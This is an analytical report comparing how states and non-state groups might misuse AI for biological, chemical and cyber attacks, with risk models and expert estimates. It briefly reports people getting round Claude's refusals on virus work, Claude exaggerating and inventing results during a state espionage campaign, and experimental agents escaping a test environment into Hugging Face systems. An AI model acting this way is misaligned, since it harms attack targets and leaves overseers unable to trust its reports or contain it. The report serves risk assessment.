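On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Of the possible misuses of AI, he gave the most weight to its potential to "change the stakes" on biological weapons, though he said it had not yet done so. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he was then asked about the danger and spoke of relatively unsophisticated attackers who might become more capable if AI safeguards failed. He said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for 25 years but had found them hard to get. He described AI's potential to generate new pathogens as a separate risk.

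The Guardian asked specialists about his warning, and some worried more about a different attacker. Filippa Lentzos, who works on science and international security at King's College London, thinks the most serious concern today is organisations and states that already have experienced scientists and secure laboratories, according to a Greek account of the article, Enikos' *MI5*. She argues that AI amplifies their expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. It could help them find ways to make a known agent more dangerous and, further in the future, to design new ones. Someone without a laboratory gets only information from an AI, and still needs materials, equipment, practical experience, and a way to test the result and produce it on a large scale.

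Lentzos has long been sceptical about the danger from novices. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) criticised headlines implying that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach. In 2026 she also made a claim about who does benefit. Amodei concedes part of this claim when he says, in a sentence quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that people who already have expertise may become able to cause destruction on an even larger scale.

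Martin Pačesa, a scientist at the University of Zurich quoted in the same article, agreed with Lentzos about the obstacles but apparently not about what AI adds. He compared a would-be attacker to a physics graduate who can sketch a nuclear bomb but cannot get the uranium, and he thinks access to materials is among the most important limits. He told the newspaper that AI won't make very much difference to someone who has the materials and facilities. If Pačesa is right, state programmes could account for most of the total risk while AI increased it only slightly. The argument that states also dominate the added risk depends on Lentzos's claim that AI amplifies expertise.

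There is a little evidence that trained scientists try to use AI for work of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in countries it didn't name had tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Digi24 adds that some found ways around the restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. One case involved planned experiments on a bird flu virus. However, legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, and nothing in these accounts shows what the researchers intended or that any of them worked for a weapons programme.

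Lentzos's category also doesn't quite match states, because she is concerned about anyone with good laboratories and experienced staff, which would include a well-funded private organisation. Today most such institutions that might plausibly build a weapon belong to governments, so the two categories largely overlap, but the overlap could shrink if laboratory work became cheap enough to hire out.

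McCallum's speech is only indirect evidence that states account for most of the risk. He said that MI5's caseload of threats from foreign states had quadrupled in ten years, as CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports, and that the service was devoting more resources to them than at any time since the Cold War. His examples were Russia paying criminals to act for it and operations linked to Iran. These show that hostile governments are active in Britain, but have no direct bearing on whether any of them would start a pandemic.

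### Which states face accusations today

The United States publishes the best-known accusations about biological weapons. The State Department's annual report on compliance with arms control agreements (2025) includes biological weapons entries for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

The charges vary in strength. The department assesses that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). In the 2024 edition, the department was about as direct on Russia, which it assessed to have an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. On Iran, it claimed only that the country hadn't abandoned its intention to do offensive research.

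The accusation against China concerns research that could have military uses. According to the department, the Chinese military continued such research on biology and toxins in 2024 and used AI in it (Washington Times, 2025). This allegation is the most relevant to AI, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret because the same research can serve medicine. Digi24 describes an example. In 2025, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States trained an AI system to predict how certain powerful toxins act on human cells, which could help in developing antidotes. American officials became worried when Chinese researchers used the results to build a tool for designing new toxins. The Chinese researchers replied that they were only trying to develop medicines.

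All four countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and deny breaking it. Russia has itself accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine, which both the United States and Ukraine deny. The treaty has no inspectorate that could settle such disputes.

It is hard to judge from outside how much confidence the American assessments deserve. The State Department prepares the report with the agreement of the US intelligence agencies and in consultation with the Departments of Defense and Energy, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), so it is more than one office's opinion. But the public version omits most of the intelligence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized one edition for assigning blame while offering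 little evidence. A longer list of countries also doesn't necessarily mean there are new programmes. The biological section covered only Russia in 2018 and several countries in 2019, which shows a change in what the department chose to publish.

American intelligence agencies have made large mistakes in both directions. They underestimated the Soviet programme for years, and in 2002 they wrongly stated, with high confidence, that Iraq had biological weapons. Any of the four entries may therefore be wrong, and a country missing from the list may still have a programme. Even if every charge is correct, the public allegations reveal little about whether any of the four countries has a contagious weapon that could kill millions.

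### Having a weapon and wanting to use it

The strongest objection to the state view is that having a capability doesn't mean wanting to use it. The Soviet Union had its smallpox weapon for years and never attacked anyone with it. The United States gave up its own biological weapons programme. Governments have territory and populations to lose, and fear of retaliation may restrain them. They also build weapons for reasons that have little to do with planned attacks, including suspicion of a rival's programme and the reluctance of large institutions to close. If states almost never attack, their superior laboratories may contribute very little risk.

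This objection has force, but it overstates how peaceful states have been. During the Second World War, the Japanese army carried out biological attacks in China that killed at least thousands of people and, by some estimates, hundreds of thousands. No terrorist has killed nearly as many people with biological weapons. Japan was fighting a country that could not retaliate with such weapons, so its conduct is better evidence about wars between unequal opponents than about a confrontation between nuclear powers.

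States also need to attack only very rarely to match the risk from lone actors. Righetti estimates that epidemics started by lone actors now cause about 2,000 expected deaths a year, and that this could rise to 14,000 if AI became a capable coach for both laboratory work and planning and nobody took further precautions. If a state's contagious weapon would kill 100 million people, an attack by any state once every 50,000 years on average would match the present risk from lone actors, and one about every 7,000 years would match the higher figure.

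These rates depend on uncertain numbers. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, which would put the break-even rate between once in 83,000 years and once in about 330. The estimate also leaves out organised groups, so states would have to attack more often than this to outweigh all non-state actors together. The figure of 100 million deaths is also an assumption, and it would be far too high for a programme like Iraq's.

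The historical record is too short to show that states fall below such rates, since even sixty years without an attack would be compatible with a rate of one attack every 300 years. Someone who thinks states contribute little risk therefore needs a reason other than this record to expect restraint, and that reason must still apply to a government that is losing a war and expects to fall.

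## The case that the answer depends on the weapon and the scale of harm

The cases for non-state actors and for states both mainly concern biological weapons that could kill millions. Someone can accept most of the facts in both and still rank the attackers differently for another weapon or a smaller death toll. On this view, no single ranking holds for every weapon and scale of harm. States might account for most of the risk from cyber attacks while terrorists with AI account for most of the risk from contagious disease. The order might also change between 10,000 deaths and 100 million, as it does in some forecasts.

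Few writers argue this directly, but it fits how some analysts describe attackers. Zhang proposes six attributes for profiling anyone who might misuse AI for cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker can have plenty of one and none of another, so a gifted programmer with no laboratory could launch a dangerous cyber attack but be unable to make a biological weapon.

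### Four properties that separate the weapons

| | Biological | Chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm spread by itself? | Yes, if the disease is contagious | No | Only if the attacker uses a worm, software that copies itself between computers |
| What equipment does it need? | A laboratory, materials and a way to test the result | Materials and delivery in proportion to the number of victims | Computers, which the attacker can rent |
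| How well can the user aim it? | Badly, if the disease is contagious | Fairly well, depending on the weather | Well for a break-in to one network, badly for a worm |
| How easily can others identify the attacker? | Often with difficulty, since an outbreak may look natural | More easily, since victims fall ill quickly and in one place | Slowly, often over months and partly from secret intelligence |

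Whether a weapon's harm spreads by itself matters most to the ranking, because the death toll then depends less on the attacker's resources. A small group that started a pandemic would not have to reach each victim. Killing more people with a chemical weapon takes more material and more delivery, so the death toll tends to follow the size of the organisation. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed 13 or 14 people in Tokyo. Iraq's air force killed up to about 5,000 in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, still short of a 10,000-death threshold. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, but over more than three years and with the support of several governments' chemical industries. States therefore rank first for chemical weapons at any high threshold, and better advice from an AI would not change that unless the AI also provided the industrial capacity.

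How precisely a weapon can be aimed and how easily its user can be identified affect who would want it, since governments have more reason than omnicidal actors to worry about blowback and retaliation. Japanese police raided Aum's premises two days after the sarin attack, but the United States took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry cyber attack of 2017. Slow identification and the low death toll may help explain why governments routinely carry out cyber attacks but almost never use biological weapons.

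### Why states lead in cyber attack

Governments can pay skilled hackers for years without needing any one operation to make money. They can break into a network long before they have a use for it and keep that access for a crisis. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, and they judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. China denied this. A criminal gang would gain little from waiting that long, since it makes its money by stealing data or demanding a ransom. Few criminals would want to cause a blackout across a whole country, as a government at war might.

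States were also early to use AI for this work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese, state-sponsored and well resourced. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one part of the operation, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Only a handful of intrusions succeeded, and the group apparently passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

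Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as when it reported login details that didn't work. The operators had to check everything, which favours organisations whose staff can recognise false results. The case is good evidence that AI can do most of the labour in a state's espionage. It is weaker evidence about how states compare with other attackers, because Anthropic can see only the use of its own models and doesn't explain how it linked the group to China.

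A later campaign is a closer example of prepared access. In October 2026 Microsoft blamed a Chinese-linked group for using an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, including energy, defence and chemical companies. Most of the attempts failed, but at many organisations the group gained high-level access that could survive efforts to remove it, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

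### Why the lead may be shrinking

GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools and used little custom software. Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and fewer resources might now be able to carry out large attacks of the same kind. Events over the following year partly supported this conclusion.

ARTEX is open-source, and criminals use it too. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the attackers stole about 8.2 million records. Most of the attacks used ARTEX. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the FBI warned in November 2026 that the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The numbers in such warnings are easy to misread. The campaign Microsoft described involved attempts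 to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* stresses that these were not confirmed breaches. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised systems, or about 7% of that total.

One person can now imitate some of what a state group does. The security company Acronis found a single operator, apparently in Taiwan, using 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and military systems. The activity looked like the work of a state-backed group, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. Researchers don't know whether the operator had any affiliation, so this may not be a case of a lone actor. Commercial AI models repeatedly refused to take part in the actual attacks, which pushed the operator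 towards weaker models.

Criminals may also be gaining access to a kind of weapon that used to take rare skill or a lot of money. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it knew of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit (a way to use a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that AI had probably produced. The attacker, a criminal group, planned to use it widely. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that Google's intervention "may have prevented" this. By November Google had also seen attackers automate finding and exploiting software flaws, with no human involved.

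Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, give a more controlled measure of what the models can do. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a simulation focused on industrial systems, which include the equipment that runs power stations and waterworks, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had always failed that simulation.

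These results overstate what an attacker could do to a well-protected target. The simulated networks were small, the models started with access to them, and nobody was defending them. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

Restrictions on the best models may give defenders only a short head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the leading models anyone can download and modify were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held, downloadable models would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 by about November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether this will happen, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

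States would keep some advantages even if everybody had the same AI model. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the automated tools Google observed trade stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A thief who needs only an afternoon can tolerate that, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to remain inside a power company for five years. Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, said in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that AI is still not a better hacker than the best human. So far, AI has narrowed the gap between states and non-state groups more in ordinary break-ins than in patient sabotage, which is the more plausible route to a large death toll.

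### Why the worst cyber attacks were not catastrophes

Two attacks in 2017 show how far a state's cyber weapon can spread. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. NotPetya, which both governments blamed on the Russian military, began in Ukraine and reached companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. North Korea and Russia deny responsibility. Like a contagious disease, NotPetya could cross borders and harm its users' own country, a risk they apparently accepted or failed to foresee.

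Neither attack came close to causing 10,000 deaths, and investigators have not established that either directly killed anyone. The worms damaged data and computers, which their owners could restore or replace. Hospitals sent patients elsewhere and companies went back to paper for days or weeks. To kill on a large scale, a cyber attack would have to stop essential services for longer than people can survive without them, over an area too wide for outside help to reach. NotPetya might pass California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, depending on how much of the lost business counts as property damage. But its cost was about a tenth of the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

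This record is a problem for the claim that no single ranking exists. Expected deaths from different weapons can be added, and if contagious disease accounts for nearly all of them, whoever accounts for most of the biological risk also accounts for most of the total. The states' lead in cyber attack would barely change that total. The choice of weapon matters much more to someone who counts economic damage or sets a low threshold for catastrophe.

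### Counting war, repression and seizures of power

States' share of the total can rise much further if misuse includes wars that governments fight with AI, repression of their own people, and attempts to take power. In the invented world with three classes of attacker, AI added 5,010 expected deaths a year, most of them from organised groups. If AI also raised the yearly chance of a great-power war that kills 100 million people by one in 10,000, it would add another 10,000 expected deaths a year. States would then account for 73% of the added risk instead of 20%, although the risk from terrorists would be unchanged.

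Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) observe in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that research on AI and war has focused almost exclusively on great powers, because writers regard a confrontation between nuclear-armed rivals as the greatest risk of catastrophe. They suspect that smaller wars matter more than this focus implies, but they don't estimate the risk of great-power war, so their work doesn't provide the missing figure for comparing it with the risk of terrorism.

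The best reason to count these harms is that the deaths are just as serious. A government that used AI to find and kill members of a minority would plainly fit the definition of misuse. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, far more than terrorists ever have. Amodei's worry about seizures of power is also a reason to attribute more of the risk to states.

One reason not to count deaths from war and persecution by governments is that governments did both long before AI. Only the additional deaths can be attributed to AI, and nobody knows how many there would be. AI might also save lives in some conflicts by helping governments manage a crisis. Another reason is that much military use of AI is lawful. A country that defends itself with autonomous weapons is not misusing them in any ordinary sense, though the two sides in a war will seldom agree on who is the defender. The remedies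 also differ, since a developer can make its public model refuse to help a terrorist, but that does little to stop an army that has its own model.

Repression and seizures of power are also hard to compare with other risks, because much of their harm isn't death. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts and kept "power centralization" separate from a category that combines weapons, including autonomous ones, with cyberattacks. The experts gave each category more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. But the survey's severity scale puts lasting authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might be closer to 100 million. Anyone who adds such a risk to expected deaths has to decide how many deaths it equals, and that choice could determine whether states or non-state groups account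 for more of the total.

States and non-state attackers also become harder to separate. A faction that uses AI to overthrow a government starts as a non-state actor but becomes the state if it wins. Wars can also make terrorists more capable, because people learn practical skills in them that a chatbot can't teach. Kempkey and colleagues think this is likely to raise terrorists' chance of success. One of their examples is drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The example is suggestive at best, because the rise came before reports that cartel members had sought drone training in Ukraine, and it involved the spread of human skill without any AI.

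Massacres and coups in which AI was an essential tool belong in the total, because they meet the same test as a terrorist attack. An analyst would do better to give totals with and without war in general. A single total that includes war mostly reflects the analyst's view of great-power conflict, so it is little help to a developer or a biosecurity official deciding which attackers to guard against.

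### AI systems that act without a human attacker

An AI system might also cause a catastrophe that no person intended. The 65–95% estimate for non-state actors excludes such systems, though its author thinks they might pose more risk than all the human categories. They would form a separate category because no human attacker chooses the target, and threatening people with punishment might not deter the system.

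The category isn't purely hypothetical. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, citing OpenAI's account, reports that in July 2026 the company's experimental AI agents left their test environment and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No one had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

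The incident is evidence that AI agents can break into a real organisation without a human attacker. It is very weak evidence that an AI system would try to kill large numbers of people, or could. People could also disagree about how to classify it. In its lawsuit, California holds the developer responsible, and by that reasoning a similar but deadly event might count as a private company's accident. If it happened inside a military programme, it might count as a state's accident.

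Counting AI systems as a separate class would shrink each human group's share of the risk but might not change the groups' order. If AI systems accounted for half of all biological risk, the forum author's best guesses would fall from about 80% to 40% for non-state actors and from about 15% to 7.5% for states. The order could change if the systems acted mainly through one kind of human organisation. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war could push governments to deploy AI before they can control it reliably, which would tie some of this risk to states, but they call this the most speculative part of their analysis.

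The size of the class can't yet be estimated from expert surveys. Saeri's panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities the highest chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, at 21.5%. That category covers malicious people, AI systems with harmful goals of their own, and malfunctions, so the figure can't be divided between human attackers and AI.

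## How estimates combine intent and capability

Numerical estimates of misuse nearly always multiply a few factors together, as the invented example with three classes of attacker did. A fuller version splits the number of attempts into two factors:

Expected deaths per year = number of potential attackers × chance that one of them tries that year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it does

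The first two factors give the attempt rate, which measures intent. The other two mostly measure capability.

Kempkey and colleagues use a shorter version, attempt rate × success rate × severity, in their study of smaller wars. They judge only whether each factor is likely to rise, not by how much. For example, they doubt that the skills terrorists learn in wars would raise the attempt rate.

When an analyst compares the risk from two classes of actor, any factor that is the same for both cancels out. If terrorists and a state programme would both release the same disease, uncertainty about its death toll makes the total risk uncertain but doesn't affect which of them contributes more. That depends on the factors that differ, especially how often each would try.

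### Righetti's estimate for lone actors

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, applies this method to the narrow case of a lone actor deliberately starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He divides the world's potential attackers into three groups by education and splits a successful attack into several steps. The table gives his central estimates for a world without further help from AI, with 90% ranges in brackets.

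| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Share who could recreate a known virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
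| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance that a release kills over 10,000 people | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

The number of people is the best-supported factor. Righetti estimates it by scaling up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the whole world.

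The chance of success in a laboratory is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could learn. The chance also depends on how long people keep trying. Of those who put in a month of effort, he assumes that about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. He based these figures on past terrorist plots and a survey, and checked them against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

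The practical obstacles include getting supplies and avoiding the police. In his summary table, Righetti labels this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but in his calculation he treats it as the share who succeed. For example, about 33,000 biologists pass the laboratory step, and 22,000 of them, or roughly 65%, also get past the practical obstacles. For people without a biology PhD, he gives 50% in the text but uses 26% in the detailed tables. Using 50% would raise the final estimate only slightly for today's world but would nearly double it for a world with more capable AI.

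He estimates the chance that a release causes an epidemic by multiplying three guesses, which gives 16%, and rounding up to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations for this estimate and withholds some details for security reasons. He bases the estimated death toll on natural epidemics.

Together these factors imply that about 89,000 people (23,000–405,000) could carry out such an attack. The chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year (0.02–1.4%), or about one epidemic every 670 years.

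Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In one, a controlled trial finds that the share of science graduates who can recreate a virus as complex as influenza is ten percentage points higher with AI. In the other, AI helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel chosen by the US national security community rates 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Without extra safeguards, the number of people able to carry out an attack would rise about elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise less, about sevenfold, to 1.0% (0.15–13%), because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to try.

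He also considers AI that could help find a more dangerous pathogen. This raises the yearly chance only to 1.3%, but it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes each epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

Because these figures cover only lone actors, they can't show who dominates the risk without comparable estimates for the other attackers.

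### Where the result comes from

Multiplying the central estimates reproduces the yearly chances fairly closely and shows which people contribute most to them.

| | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Other science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.15% | 1.13% |

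Biologists are a tiny part of the population, but they account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. Their share falls to about a fifth with AI.

Multiplying a 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports about 2,000. He ran 100,000 simulations, each with values drawn from his ranges, and reported the median result. That median differs from the product of the central estimates when a few simulations produce enormous numbers.

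The difference between a median and an average matters when comparing attackers, because expected harm is an average, and a median is largely unaffected by how bad the worst cases are. Righetti's 90% range for deaths without AI is 146 to 35,000 a year. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for quantities like this, their average would be 8,000 or 9,000, about four times the median. An analyst who compared Righetti's median with an average for states would make lone actors look less dangerous than Righetti's assumptions imply.

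The attempt rate is the weakest number in the model. For science graduates without a biology PhD, the model uses 0.03 attempts per million people per year, or one person in 33 million. Righetti's appendix gives one in a billion, with a range from one in 5 billion to one in 50 million, so the model's rate is above the top of the appendix's range.

Part of this gap could be deliberate, because the model applies the rate to people who could succeed, and they may be more willing to try. But part of it may come from an arithmetic error. Righetti's comparisons include plots to assassinate American presidents, of which he counts 32 since the Second World War. In the main text he converts this into about one plot a year for every 10 million people, but in the appendix he gets one a year for every 400 million. The appendix figure is right, since there were about 175 million American adults on average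 over those nearly eighty years.

If everyone without a biology PhD had the appendix's attempt rate, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 0.12% without AI and 0.28% with it. This keeps his assumption that AI would double the rate for these people. Today's risk would hardly change, because most of it comes from biologists, but AI would slightly more than double it instead of raising it sevenfold. The headline figure of 1.0% therefore depends heavily on how many people without specialist training would want to start an epidemic, which is what researchers know least about.

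### What the reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Righetti deliberately chose experts with different views, including Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about the biological threat. He advised each reviewer to spend about five hours on the task.

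| | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Deaths per year without AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Deaths per year with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

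The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read his reasoning and seen his numbers before answering. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed with each other. On some factors, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

The experts' estimates rise less with AI than Righetti's. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic triples, while his rises sevenfold, and their median estimate of deaths rises by only 40%. But there were only six experts, so one person changing their mind could shift a median considerably. Larger forecasting surveys provide better evidence about what specialists believe.

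### When willingness depends on ability

Multiplying average intent by average capability gives the right answer only if the two are unrelated. The earlier example of rare malice gave an expected 0.003 people who were both willing and able to release a pandemic weapon. With the same averages, that number would be about 0.03 if skilled people were ten times as likely as others to be willing, and about 0.0003 if they were a tenth as likely.

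Amodei suspects that skilled people are less likely to want mass death. Righetti assumes the reverse, giving biologists ten times the attempt rate of other graduates. His reasons are that biologists are more aware of the possibility, that people are more willing to try something if they expect to succeed, and that the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Four of his reviewers thought that a technical education makes people less likely to become violent extremists, and two thought the opposite.

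If biologists were no more willing than other graduates, Righetti's central estimates would give a yearly chance of 0.05% without AI and 0.92% with it. Today's risk would be two-thirds lower, but the risk that AI adds would fall by only about a tenth, because most of it comes from people who aren't biologists. So if Amodei is right that skill and malice rarely coincide, the world is safer now than Righetti estimates, but AI is not much less worrying.

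An attacker's skill may also affect how many people die. Righetti assumes the same death toll for every attacker, but one reviewer expected biologists to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as other graduates. Even if the difference were only 100-fold, biologists would account for about 96% of the expected deaths after AI had helped everyone else.

More capable organisations may also be more restrained. An analyst who combined a cult's willingness to kill with the Soviet Union's laboratories would repeat the mistake Leitenberg found in threat assessments.

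Governments, however, usually build a weapons programme because they have already decided that they want a weapon, so multiplying the share of states that want a weapon by the share that have one would count the same decision twice. But many governments that want a weapon would never use it first. It makes more sense to estimate the chance that a suitable programme exists, and then the chance that such a programme causes a catastrophe in a given year.

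Easier methods may also create intent. Righetti assumes that people without a biology PhD would try twice as often once they knew AI could help them. Without this assumption, his central estimates would give a yearly chance of 0.68% with AI instead of 1.13%, so nearly half of the increase comes from greater willingness to try.

Larger increases in both the attempt rate and the success rate would reinforce each other. When Righetti raises only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. Raising only their attempt rate, to one per million, keeps expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both takes expected deaths above 100,000. Kempkey and colleagues think AI help with planning would probably increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. They warn that treating connected causes separately can understate the total, but can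 also count the same cause more than once.

Even the steps within a single attack depend on one another. Someone who has succeeded at difficult laboratory work is probably more competent and determined than average, and so more likely to succeed at the next step. Suppose an attack has six steps, and half of all people would fail at each one. Treating the steps as unrelated gives a 1.6% chance of success. If everyone who passes the first step has an 80% chance at each of the others, the chance is 16%. Treating the steps as unrelated is known as the multiple-stage fallacy, and it makes estimates for long chains of steps too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about this error.

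AI could weaken this link, because people would no longer need to be exceptional to pass the laboratory step. Righetti leaves the chance of overcoming practical obstacles unchanged in his AI scenario because he guesses that the better plans AI provides would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people who got that far.

### Extrapolating from past attacks and wars

An older approach estimates risk from how often people have carried out attacks, so it needs no separate guesses about intent and capability. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives three rough estimates of the chance that biological weapons cause human extinction, only one of which separates terrorists from states.

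In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead start with published figures for accidents in risky influenza research, double them to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiply by four to cover research outside the United States. This gives a 0.016–0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. Their estimate combines accidents with misuse and isn't broken down by type of attacker.

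The remaining estimate assumes that deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, that factor is about three. If terrorists carry out one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 5 billion people is about one in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a tenth of such attacks would end in extinction, so the yearly extinction risk from terrorism is 1.4 in a million.

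For wars, a tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only about 2.6 times rarer, and about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a new war begins every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of wars that large, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This puts the risk of extinction from biological warfare at 0.5 in a million a year. Terrorism therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the combined risk, close to the forum post's best guess of about 80% for non-state actors.

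The agreement is probably a coincidence. If the terrorism curve were slightly steeper, so that each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack four times rarer instead of three, terrorism's share would fall to about 22%. Tripling the assumed role of biological weapons in extreme wars would also put war slightly ahead. The data can't determine either number, because no terrorist attack or war has killed anywhere near 5 billion people.

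The curve also fits the record of biological terrorism badly. With one attack a year, it predicts an attack with more than 100 deaths about once a decade, or five between 1970 and 2019. None happened, and biological terrorism killed nine people over that period, according to figures Righetti cites. The curve may be too high because it includes chemical attacks and appears to count injuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, which nearly all the victims survived.

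For smaller catastrophes, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the historical record more directly. They find 18 cases of actual or possible biological warfare between 1915 and 2000, and estimate a 1% yearly chance of biological warfare that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people. Their terrorism curve puts the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people at the same 1%. But one Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, and no terrorist has come close to that, so the curve seems to overstate what terrorists have been able to do so far.

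Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their models conservative because they leave out technology that could let far more people build advanced weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk. A curve fitted to past deaths doesn't separate what attackers wanted to do from what they were able to do, so it can't show what AI would change. Righetti's method can show this, but it requires far more guesses.

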